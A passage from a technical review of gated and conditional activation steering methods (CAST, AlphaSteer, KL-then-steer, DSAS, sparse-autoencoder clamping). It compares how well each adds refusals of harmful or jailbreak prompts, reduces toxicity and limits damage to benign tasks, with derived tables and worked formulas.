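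Effect kept is unreliable for Qwen 1.5 32B. The model refused 363 harmful requests unsteered, 380 with ungated steering and 390 with gated steering. Gated steering therefore added 27 refusals and ungated steering added 17, and a few different answers would change the ratio of 27/17 a lot. The higher count with gated steering is also odd. If the model's answers are repeatable, this can happen only if ungated steering undid some refusals and the gate stayed closed on those requests. Steering may have garbled some answers so badly that the refusal detector no longer counted them as refusals.

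### Thresholds differ between models

On Hermes 2 Pro, the gate fires when its score is below the threshold, so raising the threshold makes the model refuse more kinds of request. Where the gate fires above the threshold, raising it has the opposite effect. Lee and colleagues illustrate this but don't explore it further. Their main results give one threshold per model, so the table doesn't show how many more harmless requests a model would wrongly refuse if the threshold were changed to catch the remaining harmful ones.

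A threshold that works on one model can be useless on another, so an operator who changes models has to repeat the search for a threshold. Useful values for Hermes 2 Pro were between 0 and 0.1, while the harmfulness gate on Zephyr worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. The final Zephyr gate fires above 0.558 at layer 2, and the one on Danube fires above 0.05 at layer 15.

Prompts can score very close to a gate's threshold. *CAST*, an online demonstration by Lee, Padhi and colleagues, uses a gate that makes Hermes 2 Pro refuse legal questions. The gate fires when the similarity is below 0.038. Four legal questions scored between 0.030 and 0.035, and four harmless requests scored between 0.039 and 0.042. A request for a short story about a dog came within 0.0014 of a false trigger. The gate classified all eight prompts correctly, but its F1 score in the grid search was only 0.829. If precision and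 recall were equal, it would miss about one legal question in six.

### Restricting a model to one subject

Lee and colleagues also reversed the comparison, so that the gate fires on everything except one subject. A company could use this to build a health assistant that declines questions about anything but health. The target inputs are all requests outside that subject, and a miss is an off-topic question that the gate mistakes for an on-topic one.

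For this experiment, GPT-4o rewrote each of 1,300 Alpaca prompts to fit five categories: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health. The rewrites kept a similar sentence structure. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law" in the legal version. This makes the task harder than telling Sorry-Bench from Alpaca, because the gate can rely less on the form of the prompt. Each category had 700 prompts for training and 500 for testing.

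Restricting the model to hate speech worked better than restricting it to legal questions. Lee and colleagues used a separate language model to convert prompts into vectors, then measured how far each category was from the others in meaning by averaging the cosine distance between its training prompts and the other categories' test prompts. The farther the allowed category was from the others, the more the model's refusals of other subjects rose. Legal questions overlap with many subjects. A request for financial advice may mention contracts or taxes, and a legal-only gate could easily let it through. An explanation based on distance in meaning fits how the gate works, but five categories are too few to rule out other explanations.

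The restriction also extended to subjects absent from training, including gambling, financial advice and malware. An advantage of reversing the gate is that it requires examples only of requests to allow, not of everything to refuse. But any unusual wording of an allowed question may trigger a refusal.

Operators can also combine conditions, for instance by having the model refuse if a prompt looks like hate speech or a legal question. Such a gate fires whenever either detector does, so it has the false triggers of both. Lee and colleagues found that rules that add refusals can conflict with rules that remove them, weakening the added refusals.

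### Easy prompts and generous counting

The main weakness of the seven-model test is that few of its harmless prompts sound dangerous. One training example pairs a request for a misogynistic insult with a question about which continent Tunisia is in. A detector could separate many such pairs by picking up hostility or personal grievances, without representing harm. False triggers seem most likely on harmless prompts that do sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

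The test set also contains almost as many harmful prompts as harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and refusal rates matched those on Hermes 2 Pro, the gate would add 64 correct refusals and about 1,400 wrong ones in every 100,000 requests. That is still far better than ungated steering, which would add 79 correct refusals and about 90,700 wrong ones. The grid search also chose its threshold on a balanced set, and maximising F1 on realistic traffic would favour a stricter one.

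Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any phrase from a list. The list includes "sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal", "violence", "harm" and "consequences". An answer that explains how to commit a crime and adds that doing so is illegal would therefore count as a refusal. The same rule applies to all three versions of each model, so some of the error cancels out when the versions are compared, but the absolute refusal rates on harmful prompts are probably too high.

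The CAST experiment also included no benchmark of capability or fluency, so the table omits any damage to answers that aren't refusals. The demonstration suggests that this damage can be severe. Asked for a dialogue about cats, Hermes 2 Pro steered without the gate replied in part, "Please, please. But I'm sorry, I need to go. Goodbye." The gate stayed closed on all four harmless requests in the demonstration, but a false trigger would give a user text of this quality.

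Lee and colleagues didn't compare gated steering with weaker ungated steering with equal side effects. The gap on most of these models is so large that gated steering would probably still do better, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

### Later replications

In *PatchBench*, the closest replication, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) followed the CAST recipe on newer models. They used the same refusal vector and strength with and without the gate. For each model, they collected 50 harmful requests that it had answered. For each request, they generated 19 variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and 10 harmless look-alikes. Half of the look-alikes copy the structure of the harmful request and half reuse its dangerous words. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on four of the models.

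All the percentages below are derived from their results.

| Model | Effect kept | Wrong refusals of look-alikes removed | MMLU loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 76% | 49% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% | 78% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58% | 69% | 97% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 60% | 2% | not tested |

The MMLU results are similar to those in the original experiment, but the look-alike results are far worse. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gate prevented almost all of the loss on MMLU, yet the gated model refused 29% of the look-alikes, compared with 3% unsteered. An operator who tested only general knowledge would have thought the gate nearly perfect. The model refused this many look-alikes even though Canesse and colleagues had included some among the prompts they used to choose the threshold.

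The gate did nothing useful on Llama 4 Scout, the largest model tested. Ungated steering raised refusals of harmful requests from 18.0% to 62.5%, and refusals of look-alikes only from 1.4% to 5.5%. Adding the gate lowered refusals of harmful requests to 44.6% but left refusals of look-alikes almost unchanged at 5.4%. When an edit is already selective, a gate can remove much of its intended effect while preventing almost no false refusals.

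Sheng and colleagues found a larger failure when they ran CAST as a baseline for their own method. On three models, accuracy fell to 0% on both GSM8K and MATH, two sets of maths problems. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B had solved 81% of GSM8K and 45% of MATH. When they plotted the gate's scores for this model, most of the maths problems fell on the side of the threshold that triggers refusal. With CAST, the model still answered 90% of a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, down from 92%. Maths problems resemble neither the harmful prompts nor typical Alpaca instructions, but the gate can only classify them as one or the other.

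A threshold that "most" problems cross doesn't easily explain six scores of exactly zero, so the set-up may also have been faulty. This kind of collapse isn't inevitable, since Canesse and colleagues' gate on the same Llama model lowered its score on MMLU, which includes maths questions, by only 0.07 points.

Sheng and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. On Qwen 2.5 7B, CAST raised the share of failed attacks from 4% to 100% for one type of jailbreak but left it at 25% for another, called AIM. The rate would stay unchanged if the gate never fired, but also if it fired and the steering failed. Ungated steering with a different refusal vector stopped every AIM attack.

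In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested CAST on six newer models, using Lee and colleagues' five categories, and the results varied widely. Gemma 2 9B refused 90.2% of hate-speech requests, but also 20.4% of harmless ones. Llama 3.2 3B refused only 9.8% of sexual requests and 0.6% of harmless ones, which Kasliwal and colleagues attribute to a gate that failed to open. Like Sheng and colleagues, they were proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to tune CAST well. But CAST's sensitivity to its settings is itself a practical problem, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

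In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) added a CAST-style gate to five steering methods. Their refusal experiment doesn't test Lee and colleagues' result because it removes refusals instead of adding them. They chose not to test adding refusals, partly because adding a refusal vector tends to make models refuse everything, which is the problem CAST was designed to solve.

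## How much harm one false trigger does, and attempts to reduce it

Even a good gate sometimes fires on a harmless prompt. That prompt then gets the same edit as it would under ungated steering, so the average loss from steering every harmless prompt is an estimate of the harm from one false trigger. If ungated steering lowers accuracy by 30 points, ten false triggers lead to about three fewer correct answers. The estimate may be too low for questions that sound dangerous, like the one about killing a Python process.

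### A refusal feature that ruins maths and history answers

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered models with sparse autoencoder features instead of averaged differences. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to turn a hidden state into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the hidden state from that list. Each entry in the list is a feature, and many features seem to match a recognisable topic or behaviour. The autoencoder for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, takes the hidden state after the sixth layer as input and has 24,576 features, of which 32 are active at a time.

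To steer, O'Brien and colleagues clamp one feature, which means setting it to a constant c whatever its natural value z. They also add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce, so the edit amounts to

h′ = h + (c − z)d

where d is the direction that the feature contributes to the hidden state. When the feature is inactive, z is 0 and this is ordinary steering with vector d and strength c. Clamping has an awkward side effect. If the feature already stands at 3 on a bomb request, a clamp of 12 adds only 9, while a maths question on which it stands at 0 gets the full 12.

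They found their feature with a single prompt, a request for a manual on making Molotov cocktails. Phi-3 Mini refused, and 52 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped each one to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and chose the feature that most increased refusals of harmful prompts. In the main experiment, they clamped it on every input.

With a clamp of 12, the refusal rate on Wild Guard, a test set with many role-play and "hypothetical" requests, rose from 58% to 96% for harmful prompts and from 6% to 68% for harmless ones. A false trigger on a harmless prompt like these would therefore turn an answer into a refusal about six times in ten. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, wrong refusals rose from 22% to 46%.

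Scores on benchmarks unrelated to safety also fell. Accuracy dropped from 83% to 36% on GSM8K and from 69% to 36% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among these answers. The model got the questions wrong, and on MMLU it picked option C far more often than any other letter. Among the MMLU subjects, accuracy fell by 54 points on high-school world history and 48 on marketing. Running the model through the autoencoder without clamping anything changed the scores by only about 3 points, so the autoencoder itself wasn't the cause.

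Clamping a feature unrelated to refusal can also do damage. In a control experiment, clamping a feature for Western philosophy reduced accuracy even further on some benchmarks. The model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles and answered a question about cancelling a mobile subscription with a discussion of Kant. It's hard to predict from a steering direction which other behaviours it will affect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, and similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23% of these cross-effects.

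On Llama 3.1 8B, they varied the clamp, which shows how quickly the harm grows. All figures are percentages, for the better of the two features they tested:

| Clamp | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused (Wild Guard) | Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 68.0 | 78.9 |
| 1.0 | 67.5 | 5.4 | 8.4 | 66.8 | 83.9 |
| 2.0 | 76.5 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 63.4 | 76.6 |
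| 2.5 | 80.0 | 11.9 | 8.0 | 59.1 | 60.7 |
| 3.0 | 82.2 | 16.2 | 9.6 | 53.1 | 7.1 |
| 4.0 | 84.5 | 25.0 | 15.2 | 40.0 | 0.4 |

Raising the clamp from 2 to 3 increases correct refusals by 6 points but lowers the GSM8K score by 70. The XSTest score barely changes, so an operator who tested only for over-refusal would think a false trigger does almost no harm. GSM8K scores probably fall before MMLU scores because a GSM8K answer is a chain of reasoning that one bad step can spoil, while an MMLU answer is a single letter.

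Damage grows faster than the wanted effect as an edit gets stronger, so a slightly weaker edit can avoid much of the damage while keeping most of the effect. On Phi-3 Mini, a clamp of 10 kept 86% of the refusals that a clamp of 12 added on harmful Wild Guard prompts. It lowered MMLU by 10 points instead of 33, and GSM8K by 13 instead of 47. An operator who uses a gate gets this reduction in damage in addition to the reduction from the gate itself.

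O'Brien and colleagues also tried a gate, a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier that switches on the clamp of 12 only if the prompt looks unsafe. The gated clamp kept 73% of the added refusals on harmful Wild Guard prompts. The gate removed 95% of the added refusals on harmless Wild Guard prompts, 92% of the loss on MMLU and all of the loss on GSM8K. If the clamp hurt the MMLU questions that triggered it as much as it hurt the average question, the classifier must have fired on about 8% of them, which is a high rate for school and university exam questions. The classifier comes from the makers of Wild Guard, so it may do less well on other harmful prompts.

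### Training the model to tolerate steering

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, assumed that classifiers would make mistakes and tried to make those mistakes cheap. Their method, KL-then-steer (KTS), first fine-tunes the model so that steering changes little on ordinary prompts, and then steers the fine-tuned model. The training minimises

loss = average over v of KL(new model steered with v ‖ original model unsteered)

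KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

The KL divergence between the steered and original models' predictions is 0 when the predictions agree. Suppose the original model would begin its answer about Superman with "The" 90% of the time and "I" 10% of the time, while the steered model would use each 50% of the time. The divergence is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and training pushes it towards 0.

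For each batch of training text, the algorithm draws a steering vector and a strength at random. The vectors come from contrasting sentences about concepts such as crime or anger with sentences about harmless ones such as tennis. About one batch in eight gets no vector, which helps the model keep its quality when it isn't steered. The training text is 200,000 ordinary conversations.

In theory, this could make the model ignore steering altogether, even on a bomb request. Stickland and colleagues acknowledge this risk but found that steering still works on jailbreaks, which they attribute to jailbreaks looking so different from the training conversations. Like a gate, the fine-tuned weights thus help limit steering to harmful requests. They may also miss some of those requests, because the model could resist steering on a harmful request in everyday language as it does on harmless ones.

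They tested KTS on Llama 2 7B Chat with two gates. One was a logistic probe at layer 20, and the other was Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier. Helpfulness is the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of 10. Each entry below gives the share of successful attacks on their jailbreak benchmark, then the MT-Bench score, with steering at a strength of 0.5:

| Steering | Original model | KTS model |
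|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% / 6.53 | 20.4% / 6.63 |
| Every prompt | 19.3% / 6.05 | 17.7% / 6.43 |
| Probe as gate | 19.6% / 6.43 | 19.6% / 6.59 |
| Llama Guard 2 as gate | 20.0% / 6.53 | 19.2% / 6.63 |

The MT-Bench scores fit the rule that total damage is the false-trigger rate times the harm per trigger. The probe fired on 20% of the MT-Bench questions. Steering every question lowered the original model's score by 0.48 points, and steering only when the probe fired lowered it by 0.10, about a fifth as much. For the KTS model, the drops were 0.20 and 0.04, again a fifth. KTS therefore cut the harm per false trigger by more than half. With only 80 questions, the close match is partly luck. Llama Guard 2 fired on none of the questions, so with that gate there was no damage for KTS to reduce.

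But the gates removed much of the safety benefit. Steering every prompt lowered attack success on the KTS model by 2.7 points, while steering only the prompts the probe flagged lowered it by just 0.8 points, even though the probe flagged 67% of the benchmark. The probe apparently missed many of the prompts where steering could have made a difference. Some of the unflagged prompts, such as requests for crime fiction, were not clearly harmful, so 67% isn't quite the probe's recall.

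KTS also protects less as steering gets stronger. At a strength of 0.75, steering every prompt lowered the original model's MT-Bench score by 1.86 points and the KTS model's by 1.46. But the protection extended to a different kind of steering. When Stickland and colleagues steered the same KTS model away from agreeing with answers that users suggest, it picked the suggested answer 35% of the time, compared with 41% for the original model steered at the same strength. The KTS model was also right more often.

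According to the abstract, the best method prevents 44% of jailbreak attacks, but that method combines KTS with separate fine-tuning on harmful requests and good responses to them. The paper's tables give reductions of 33% and 48% for two versions of the combination, and 13% for KTS with steering but without that fine-tuning.

A later paper, *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), makes the two aims explicit. It replaces part of one layer with a sparse network and leaves the rest of the model alone. The training has a KL term like the one in KTS, but also a term that rewards the wanted behaviour under steering, so it relies less on target inputs happening to look unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues studied the opposite side effect to over-refusal, in which steering models to accept correction made them comply with more harmful requests. On Gemma 3 4B, the replacement lowered harmful compliance under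 one steering method from 42% to 14% on three datasets not used in training. This is good evidence that protection can carry over to new examples of the same kind, but they didn't test whether it prevents wrong refusals.

Two other methods change the edit instead of the model. *OPIUM* (2026) optimises the steering vector to limit side effects and uses over-refusal as one of its test cases. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) finds the least disruptive edit that moves the hidden state a fixed distance in the wanted direction.

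### Making the edit vanish on harmless inputs

A false trigger would do almost no harm if the edit were close to zero on harmless prompts. O'Brien and colleagues tried a simple version of this, multiplying the refusal feature by a constant instead of clamping it, which would leave a feature at 0 unchanged. Multiplying by 500 raised refusals of safe XSTest questions from 22% to 74%, but refusals of unsafe ones only from 90.5% to 91.5%, and it lowered MMLU accuracy to 2%. They had multiplied the feature's raw score, which is seldom exactly 0 even on ordinary text, and multiplying a small score by 500 can give a large value.

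AlphaSteer, the method that Sheng and colleagues proposed, looks for a better signal to multiply. It replaces the fixed vector v with a matrix Δ times the hidden state:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ is the strength. The matrix should make Δh ≈ 0 for benign prompts and Δh ≈ r for harmful ones, where r is an ordinary refusal vector.

The first condition uses the null space of the benign hidden states, which is the set of directions in which none of them has any component. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and three benign prompts give (2, 0), (5, 0) and (−1, 0). All three lie on the horizontal axis, so the null space is the vertical axis. To find it by calculation, put the benign states side by side as the columns of a matrix H and compute HHᵀ:

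HHᵀ = [30, 0; 0, 0]

The semicolon separates the rows. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the horizontal direction, with eigenvalue 30, and the vertical direction, with eigenvalue 0. Each eigenvalue here is the sum of the benign states' squared components along its direction, so 0 means that no benign state has any component there. The projection P keeps only the directions with eigenvalue 0 and turns (a, b) into (0, b). It turns every benign state into (0, 0), so the edit on benign prompts is zero whatever matrix is applied after P.

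The second condition is a regression. Say that a harmful prompt gives (3, 2) and the refusal vector is r = (1, 3). The projection turns (3, 2) into (0, 2), and the regression looks for a matrix that turns (0, 2) into (1, 3). The result is

Δh = (b/2) r

for any hidden state (a, b). The harmful prompt gets exactly r, and (5, 0) gets nothing. With many harmful prompts, the regression finds the best compromise, and a penalty keeps the matrix from growing too large.

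The same form holds in thousands of dimensions. Because the regression has the same target r for every harmful prompt, its solution is always a single score times r:

Δh = (w · h) r

AlphaSteer is therefore a graded gate with a linear probe w, and the null-space step makes w score benign training prompts at about 0. Unlike the probes in most gates, w has no threshold and no logistic function to keep its score between 0 and 1. In the example, AlphaSteer would add half the refusal vector to an unfamiliar harmless prompt at (4, 1), but a fifth of it to a disguised bomb request at (3, 0.4). It would push a harmful prompt at (3, −1) away from refusal.

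No direction in real hidden states is perfectly empty. Sheng and colleagues treat the 60% of directions with the smallest eigenvalues as empty, so the edit on benign prompts is small but not zero. They used about 14,000 benign prompts, mostly from Alpaca, and 2,000 harmful ones that included none of the attack types in the test. Computing the matrices for Llama 3.1 8B took 90 seconds.

The AlphaSteer paper tests its method on seven types of jailbreak and four benign benchmarks: XSTest, general instructions, MATH and GSM8K. The entries below are averages without steering, with r added to every prompt, and with AlphaSteer, in that order. The last two columns are derived and assume that both edits had comparable strength.

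| Model | Failed attacks (%) | Benign score | Effect kept | Cost removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 / 100 / 93 | 67.1 / 29.1 / 67.3 | 86% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21 / 100 / 97 | 77.6 / 19.7 / 75.9 | 97% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25 / 99 / 98 | 63.8 / 2.4 / 62.4 | 98% | 98% |

These results are better than those for CAST in most of the earlier experiments. They also compare well with weaker ungated steering. When Sheng and colleagues varied the strength of r, ungated steering left the benign scores intact only at low strengths, where it stopped fewer attacks.

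### Where the protection runs out

The null-space guarantee covers only hidden states like those of the benign training prompts. Sheng and colleagues tested this by cutting the benign set from about 14,000 prompts to 3,000. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of safe XSTest questions that the model answered fell from 91% to 58%, and accuracy on MATH fell from 46% to 37%. With 1,000 prompts, the model stopped nearly every attack, but its scores on benign prompts fell further. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that more benign examples also improved scores on ordinary tasks in models that process images as well as text.

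Leaving just the maths problems out of the benign set did much less damage. Llama's scores on MATH and GSM8K didn't fall, and the largest drop on any model was 4 points, for Qwen on GSM8K. To explain this, Sheng and colleagues measured coverage, the share of a hidden state's squared length that lies within the main directions of the benign training set. For maths problems it fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. But because coverage uses squared lengths, even a coverage of 0.92 leaves a component with 28% of the hidden state's length outside the protected directions, and the edit depends on whether the probe responds to that component.

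In AlphaSteer, the share of directions treated as empty works much like a gate's threshold. Raising it from 10% to 99% increased the share of attacks stopped on Llama from 82% to 99%, but lowered the benign score from 67 to 42. The default of 60% lies on a flat part of the curve, where an operator gives up little protection against attacks and little benign performance.

Some attacks also get too little of the edit. On Llama, the plain refusal vector stopped every attack that hid the request in a cipher, while AlphaSteer stopped 63%. For three types of attack that scramble the order of letters or words, AlphaSteer stopped between 0% and 15% with the steering strength λ at 0.4, and between 84% and 100% with λ at 0.5. A less disguised type of attack needed a λ of only 0.1. Scrambled requests need a larger λ probably because they score low on the probe, but a larger λ also multiplies any edit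 that harmless prompts receive.

Canesse and colleagues tested AlphaSteer on the same harmful requests and harmless look-alikes as CAST. These percentages are derived from their results, with the same ungated steering as the reference:

| Model | Effect kept | Wrong refusals of look-alikes removed | MMLU loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 94% | 86% | 77% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 91% | 52% |
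| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 53% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69% | 94% | 41% |

On all four models, AlphaSteer kept more of the effect than CAST and prevented more wrong refusals of look-alikes, but it did worse on MMLU. It lowered the MMLU scores of Mistral and Gemma by about 10 points each, while CAST lowered them by about 1 point or less. CAST leaves the answer unchanged when its gate is closed, but AlphaSteer has no closed state, so any prompt unlike its benign training set can get a partial edit, which may be enough to change the answer.

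Prompt format may be part of the problem. MMLU questions are multiple-choice and come after five worked examples, so they don't look much like short everyday instructions. On Llama, where AlphaSteer wrongly refused 26% of the look-alikes, Canesse and colleagues traced most of the damage to those that copied the structure of a harmful request, and little to those that reused its dangerous words. Adding more formats to the benign set might help. A cut-off that sets low scores to zero would also leave many of these prompts unsteered, but harmful requests that score just below it would again be missed entirely.

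## Reducing toxic text with graded gates: the DSAS experiment

AlphaSteer's edit grows with its probe's score and has no upper limit. DSAS, from Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, also varies the strength of its edit, but it uses a gate between 0 and 1, which it recalculates for every token at every steered layer. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested it mainly on toxic text, such as profanity and insults. A few words can make a passage toxic, so a gate that picked out those words could leave the rest alone.

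### A gate trained on 64 sentences

DSAS's blend of the original and the edited hidden state works with any edit T, not only with adding a vector:

h′ = (1 − g(h))h + g(h)T(h)

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tried three edits to the hidden state. CAA is the averaged-difference method of Panickssery and colleagues. ITI (inference-time intervention) pushes the state straight across a classifier's boundary between two kinds of text. LinEAS scales and shifts each number in the state so that the states for toxic sentences are distributed like those for non-toxic ones.

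The edits come from 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The gate uses the same toxic sentences and 32 other non-toxic ones, called the control set. At each layer, DSAS averages the hidden states over each sentence, reduces each average to five numbers with PCA and fits a logistic regression probe. PCA is meant to prevent overfitting, since a probe with only 64 examples and thousands of numbers per hidden state could easily separate the two groups by chance. The probes were about as accurate without PCA, and its clearest benefit was faster training.

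The gated edit also needs a higher strength α than usual. CAA and LinEAS set the size of the edit from the difference between average toxic and harmless sentences. Most words even in a toxic sentence are harmless, which shrinks this difference. The tokens that the gate scores as toxic lie farther from the harmless ones. On Gemma 2 2B, they were 2.84 times as far away, so moving a toxic token all the way there would take a strength near 3.

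### Toxicity, fluency and knowledge

The experiment used Gemma 2 2B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. To measure toxicity, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues gave the models prompts from TET, a dataset designed to provoke toxic answers, and scored the answers with a classifier. MMLU served as the test of knowledge. For fluency, they used perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

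Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th token of the real text. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 14 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

They then varied α from 0 to 10, with and without the gate, and plotted toxicity against each of the other two measures. These plots allow the gated and ungated edits to be compared at equal levels of side effects, which the original CAST experiment did not do. For all three edits, the gated version had higher MMLU accuracy and lower perplexity at a given level of toxicity. Results on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and programming were mostly similar. On the smaller Qwen model, the gate made no difference to LinEAS's programming results, which the ungated edit had not harmed.

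For a more compact comparison, they took the lowest toxicity each method could reach without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3% of its original value. MERA, one of the rival methods, makes the smallest edit that brings a probe's score down to a threshold. Each entry gives toxicity (%), perplexity and MMLU accuracy (%):

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
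|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 / 13.7 / 60.8 | 18.5 / 14.8 / 53.1 | 29.4 / 10.7 / 74.2 |
| CAA | 13.7 / 14.3 / 60.0 | 4.5 / 15.5 / 51.8 | 14.2 / 11.1 / 73.1 |
| CAA + DSAS | 8.6 / 14.2 / 59.8 | 3.5 / 14.8 / 51.8 | 9.8 / 11.0 / 73.0 |
| ITI | 16.5 / 14.0 / 59.8 | 7.0 / 15.0 / 52.2 | 18.8 / 11.0 / 72.7 |
| ITI + DSAS | 11.8 / 14.1 / 60.0 | 3.2 / 14.9 / 51.5 | 13.8 / 11.1 / 72.7 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 / 14.0 / 59.2 | 6.5 / 14.8 / 52.0 | 15.6 / 11.0 / 73.6 |
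| LinEAS + DSAS | 4.0 / 14.3 / 59.5 | 2.3 / 15.5 / 51.6 | 12.8 / 11.1 / 73.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 / 14.3 / 59.1 | 14.1 / 14.8 / 53.1 | 11.1 / 11.1 / 74.3 |
| MERA | 13.2 / 14.0 / 59.3 | 4.6 / 14.9 / 52.2 | 15.3 / 11.0 / 72.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 / 14.2 / 60.0 | 6.9 / 15.3 / 52.9 | 16.3 / 11.1 / 72.7 |

On Gemma, CAA has the same MMLU accuracy with and without DSAS, but the gated edit is stronger. It lowers toxicity to 3.5%, compared with 4.5% for ungated CAA, and perplexity is no higher than the unsteered model's, whereas ungated CAA raises it by almost the full 5% allowed. The gain is larger on the two Qwen models, where the gate removes about a third of the toxicity that CAA leaves.

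CAST kept Gemma's MMLU accuracy and fluency almost unchanged, but it left most of the toxicity in place. It lowered toxicity by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 14 for ungated CAA. The gate rarely fired, which explains both the small side effects and the small drop in toxicity. Raising the steering strength didn't help, because CAST doesn't edit an answer when the gate stays closed.

The other CAST results are better than the DSAS paper suggests. On the larger Qwen model, CAST had lower toxicity than DSAS with ITI or LinEAS and lost no MMLU accuracy, although Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues write that DSAS dominates the whole trade-off curve. Only CAA with DSAS had lower toxicity than CAST. CAST also uses its own steering vector and layers, so comparing it with DSAS doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. Comparing each edit with and without DSAS does, and the gated version did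 better in all nine of those comparisons.

AlphaSteer did worse than ungated CAA on two of the three models. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues attribute its poor results to overfitting on little data. With a few dozen sentences instead of the thousands that Sheng and colleagues used, the activations seem to have no component in almost any direction, which makes the null space hard to estimate.

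*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) also chose steering settings under limits on capability loss, and found that these settings could still damage capabilities not covered by the benchmarks used for those limits.

### How much damage the gate removes

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also report results at fixed strengths of 1 without the gate and 2 with it. The percentages below are derived from those results. The gated edit can keep more than 100% of the effect because its nominal strength is twice as high.

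| Model and edit | Toxicity reduction kept | Perplexity increase removed | MMLU loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, CAA | 107% | 57% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, ITI | 136% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, LinEAS | 100% | almost no increase | 78% |
| Gemma 2 2B, CAA | 107% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ITI | 106% | 79% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, LinEAS | 89% | no increase | 65% |

These gates remove much less of the damage than the CAST gates did in the refusal experiment, partly because the steering strength is doubled. At α = 2, a benign token gets a smaller edit than it would from ungated steering at α = 1 only if its gate value is below 0.5. On Gemma with CAA, the gate removed all the damage on Wikipedia sentences and none on MMLU, which would happen if its values were low on Wikipedia and averaged about 0.5 on MMLU. As with AlphaSteer, the cause may be the format of MMLU prompts, which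 look less like the control sentences than Wikipedia sentences do.

### Harmless because it is nonsense

None of these measures covers the quality of the model's responses to toxic prompts. Perplexity and MMLU use benign text, and the responses to TET prompts are scored only for toxicity, on which gibberish scores very well. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues applied CAA at a different point inside the layers of the smaller Qwen model, toxicity fell to 0%, but perplexity rose above 100 and MMLU accuracy fell below 25%, the score for guessing. Adding the gate didn't prevent this.

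A demonstration with bananas in place of toxic content suggests that this can also happen when the gate works. The edit steers towards refusals, and the control set contains sentences about other subjects. Ungated CAA switched to programming when given the opening of a fairy tale, while the gated version continued the story. But when given a sentence about a monkey that eats bananas, the gated version avoided bananas and wrote incoherently about text files and positive numbers.

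A gate allows a high α because it protects benign text, but target inputs still receive the full edit. Some of the extra reduction in toxicity may therefore come from answers that no longer make sense. Scoring the steered answers for relevance or fluency would show whether it does.

### How accurate the gate is

To see whether the gate's values behave like probabilities, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues applied it to 600 new comments, half of them toxic. They sorted the scores into 15 bins and calculated the expected calibration error:

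ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |share toxic in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of scores in bin b and n is the total. The error was between 0.025 and 0.049 on the three models. In a group of comments whose gate scores average 0.7, roughly 65% to 75% are toxic. Rescaling the scores hardly reduced the error.

Although the gate was well calibrated, it classified only 76% to 80% of the comments correctly at a cut-off of 0.5, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88.

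The calibration test also makes the gate look better calibrated than it is, for two reasons. It pools the scores from all layers, so overconfidence at one layer can cancel underconfidence at another. It also uses equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, whereas toxic text is rare in real traffic, and DSAS uses the score as a steering strength without Elkan's correction for that difference.

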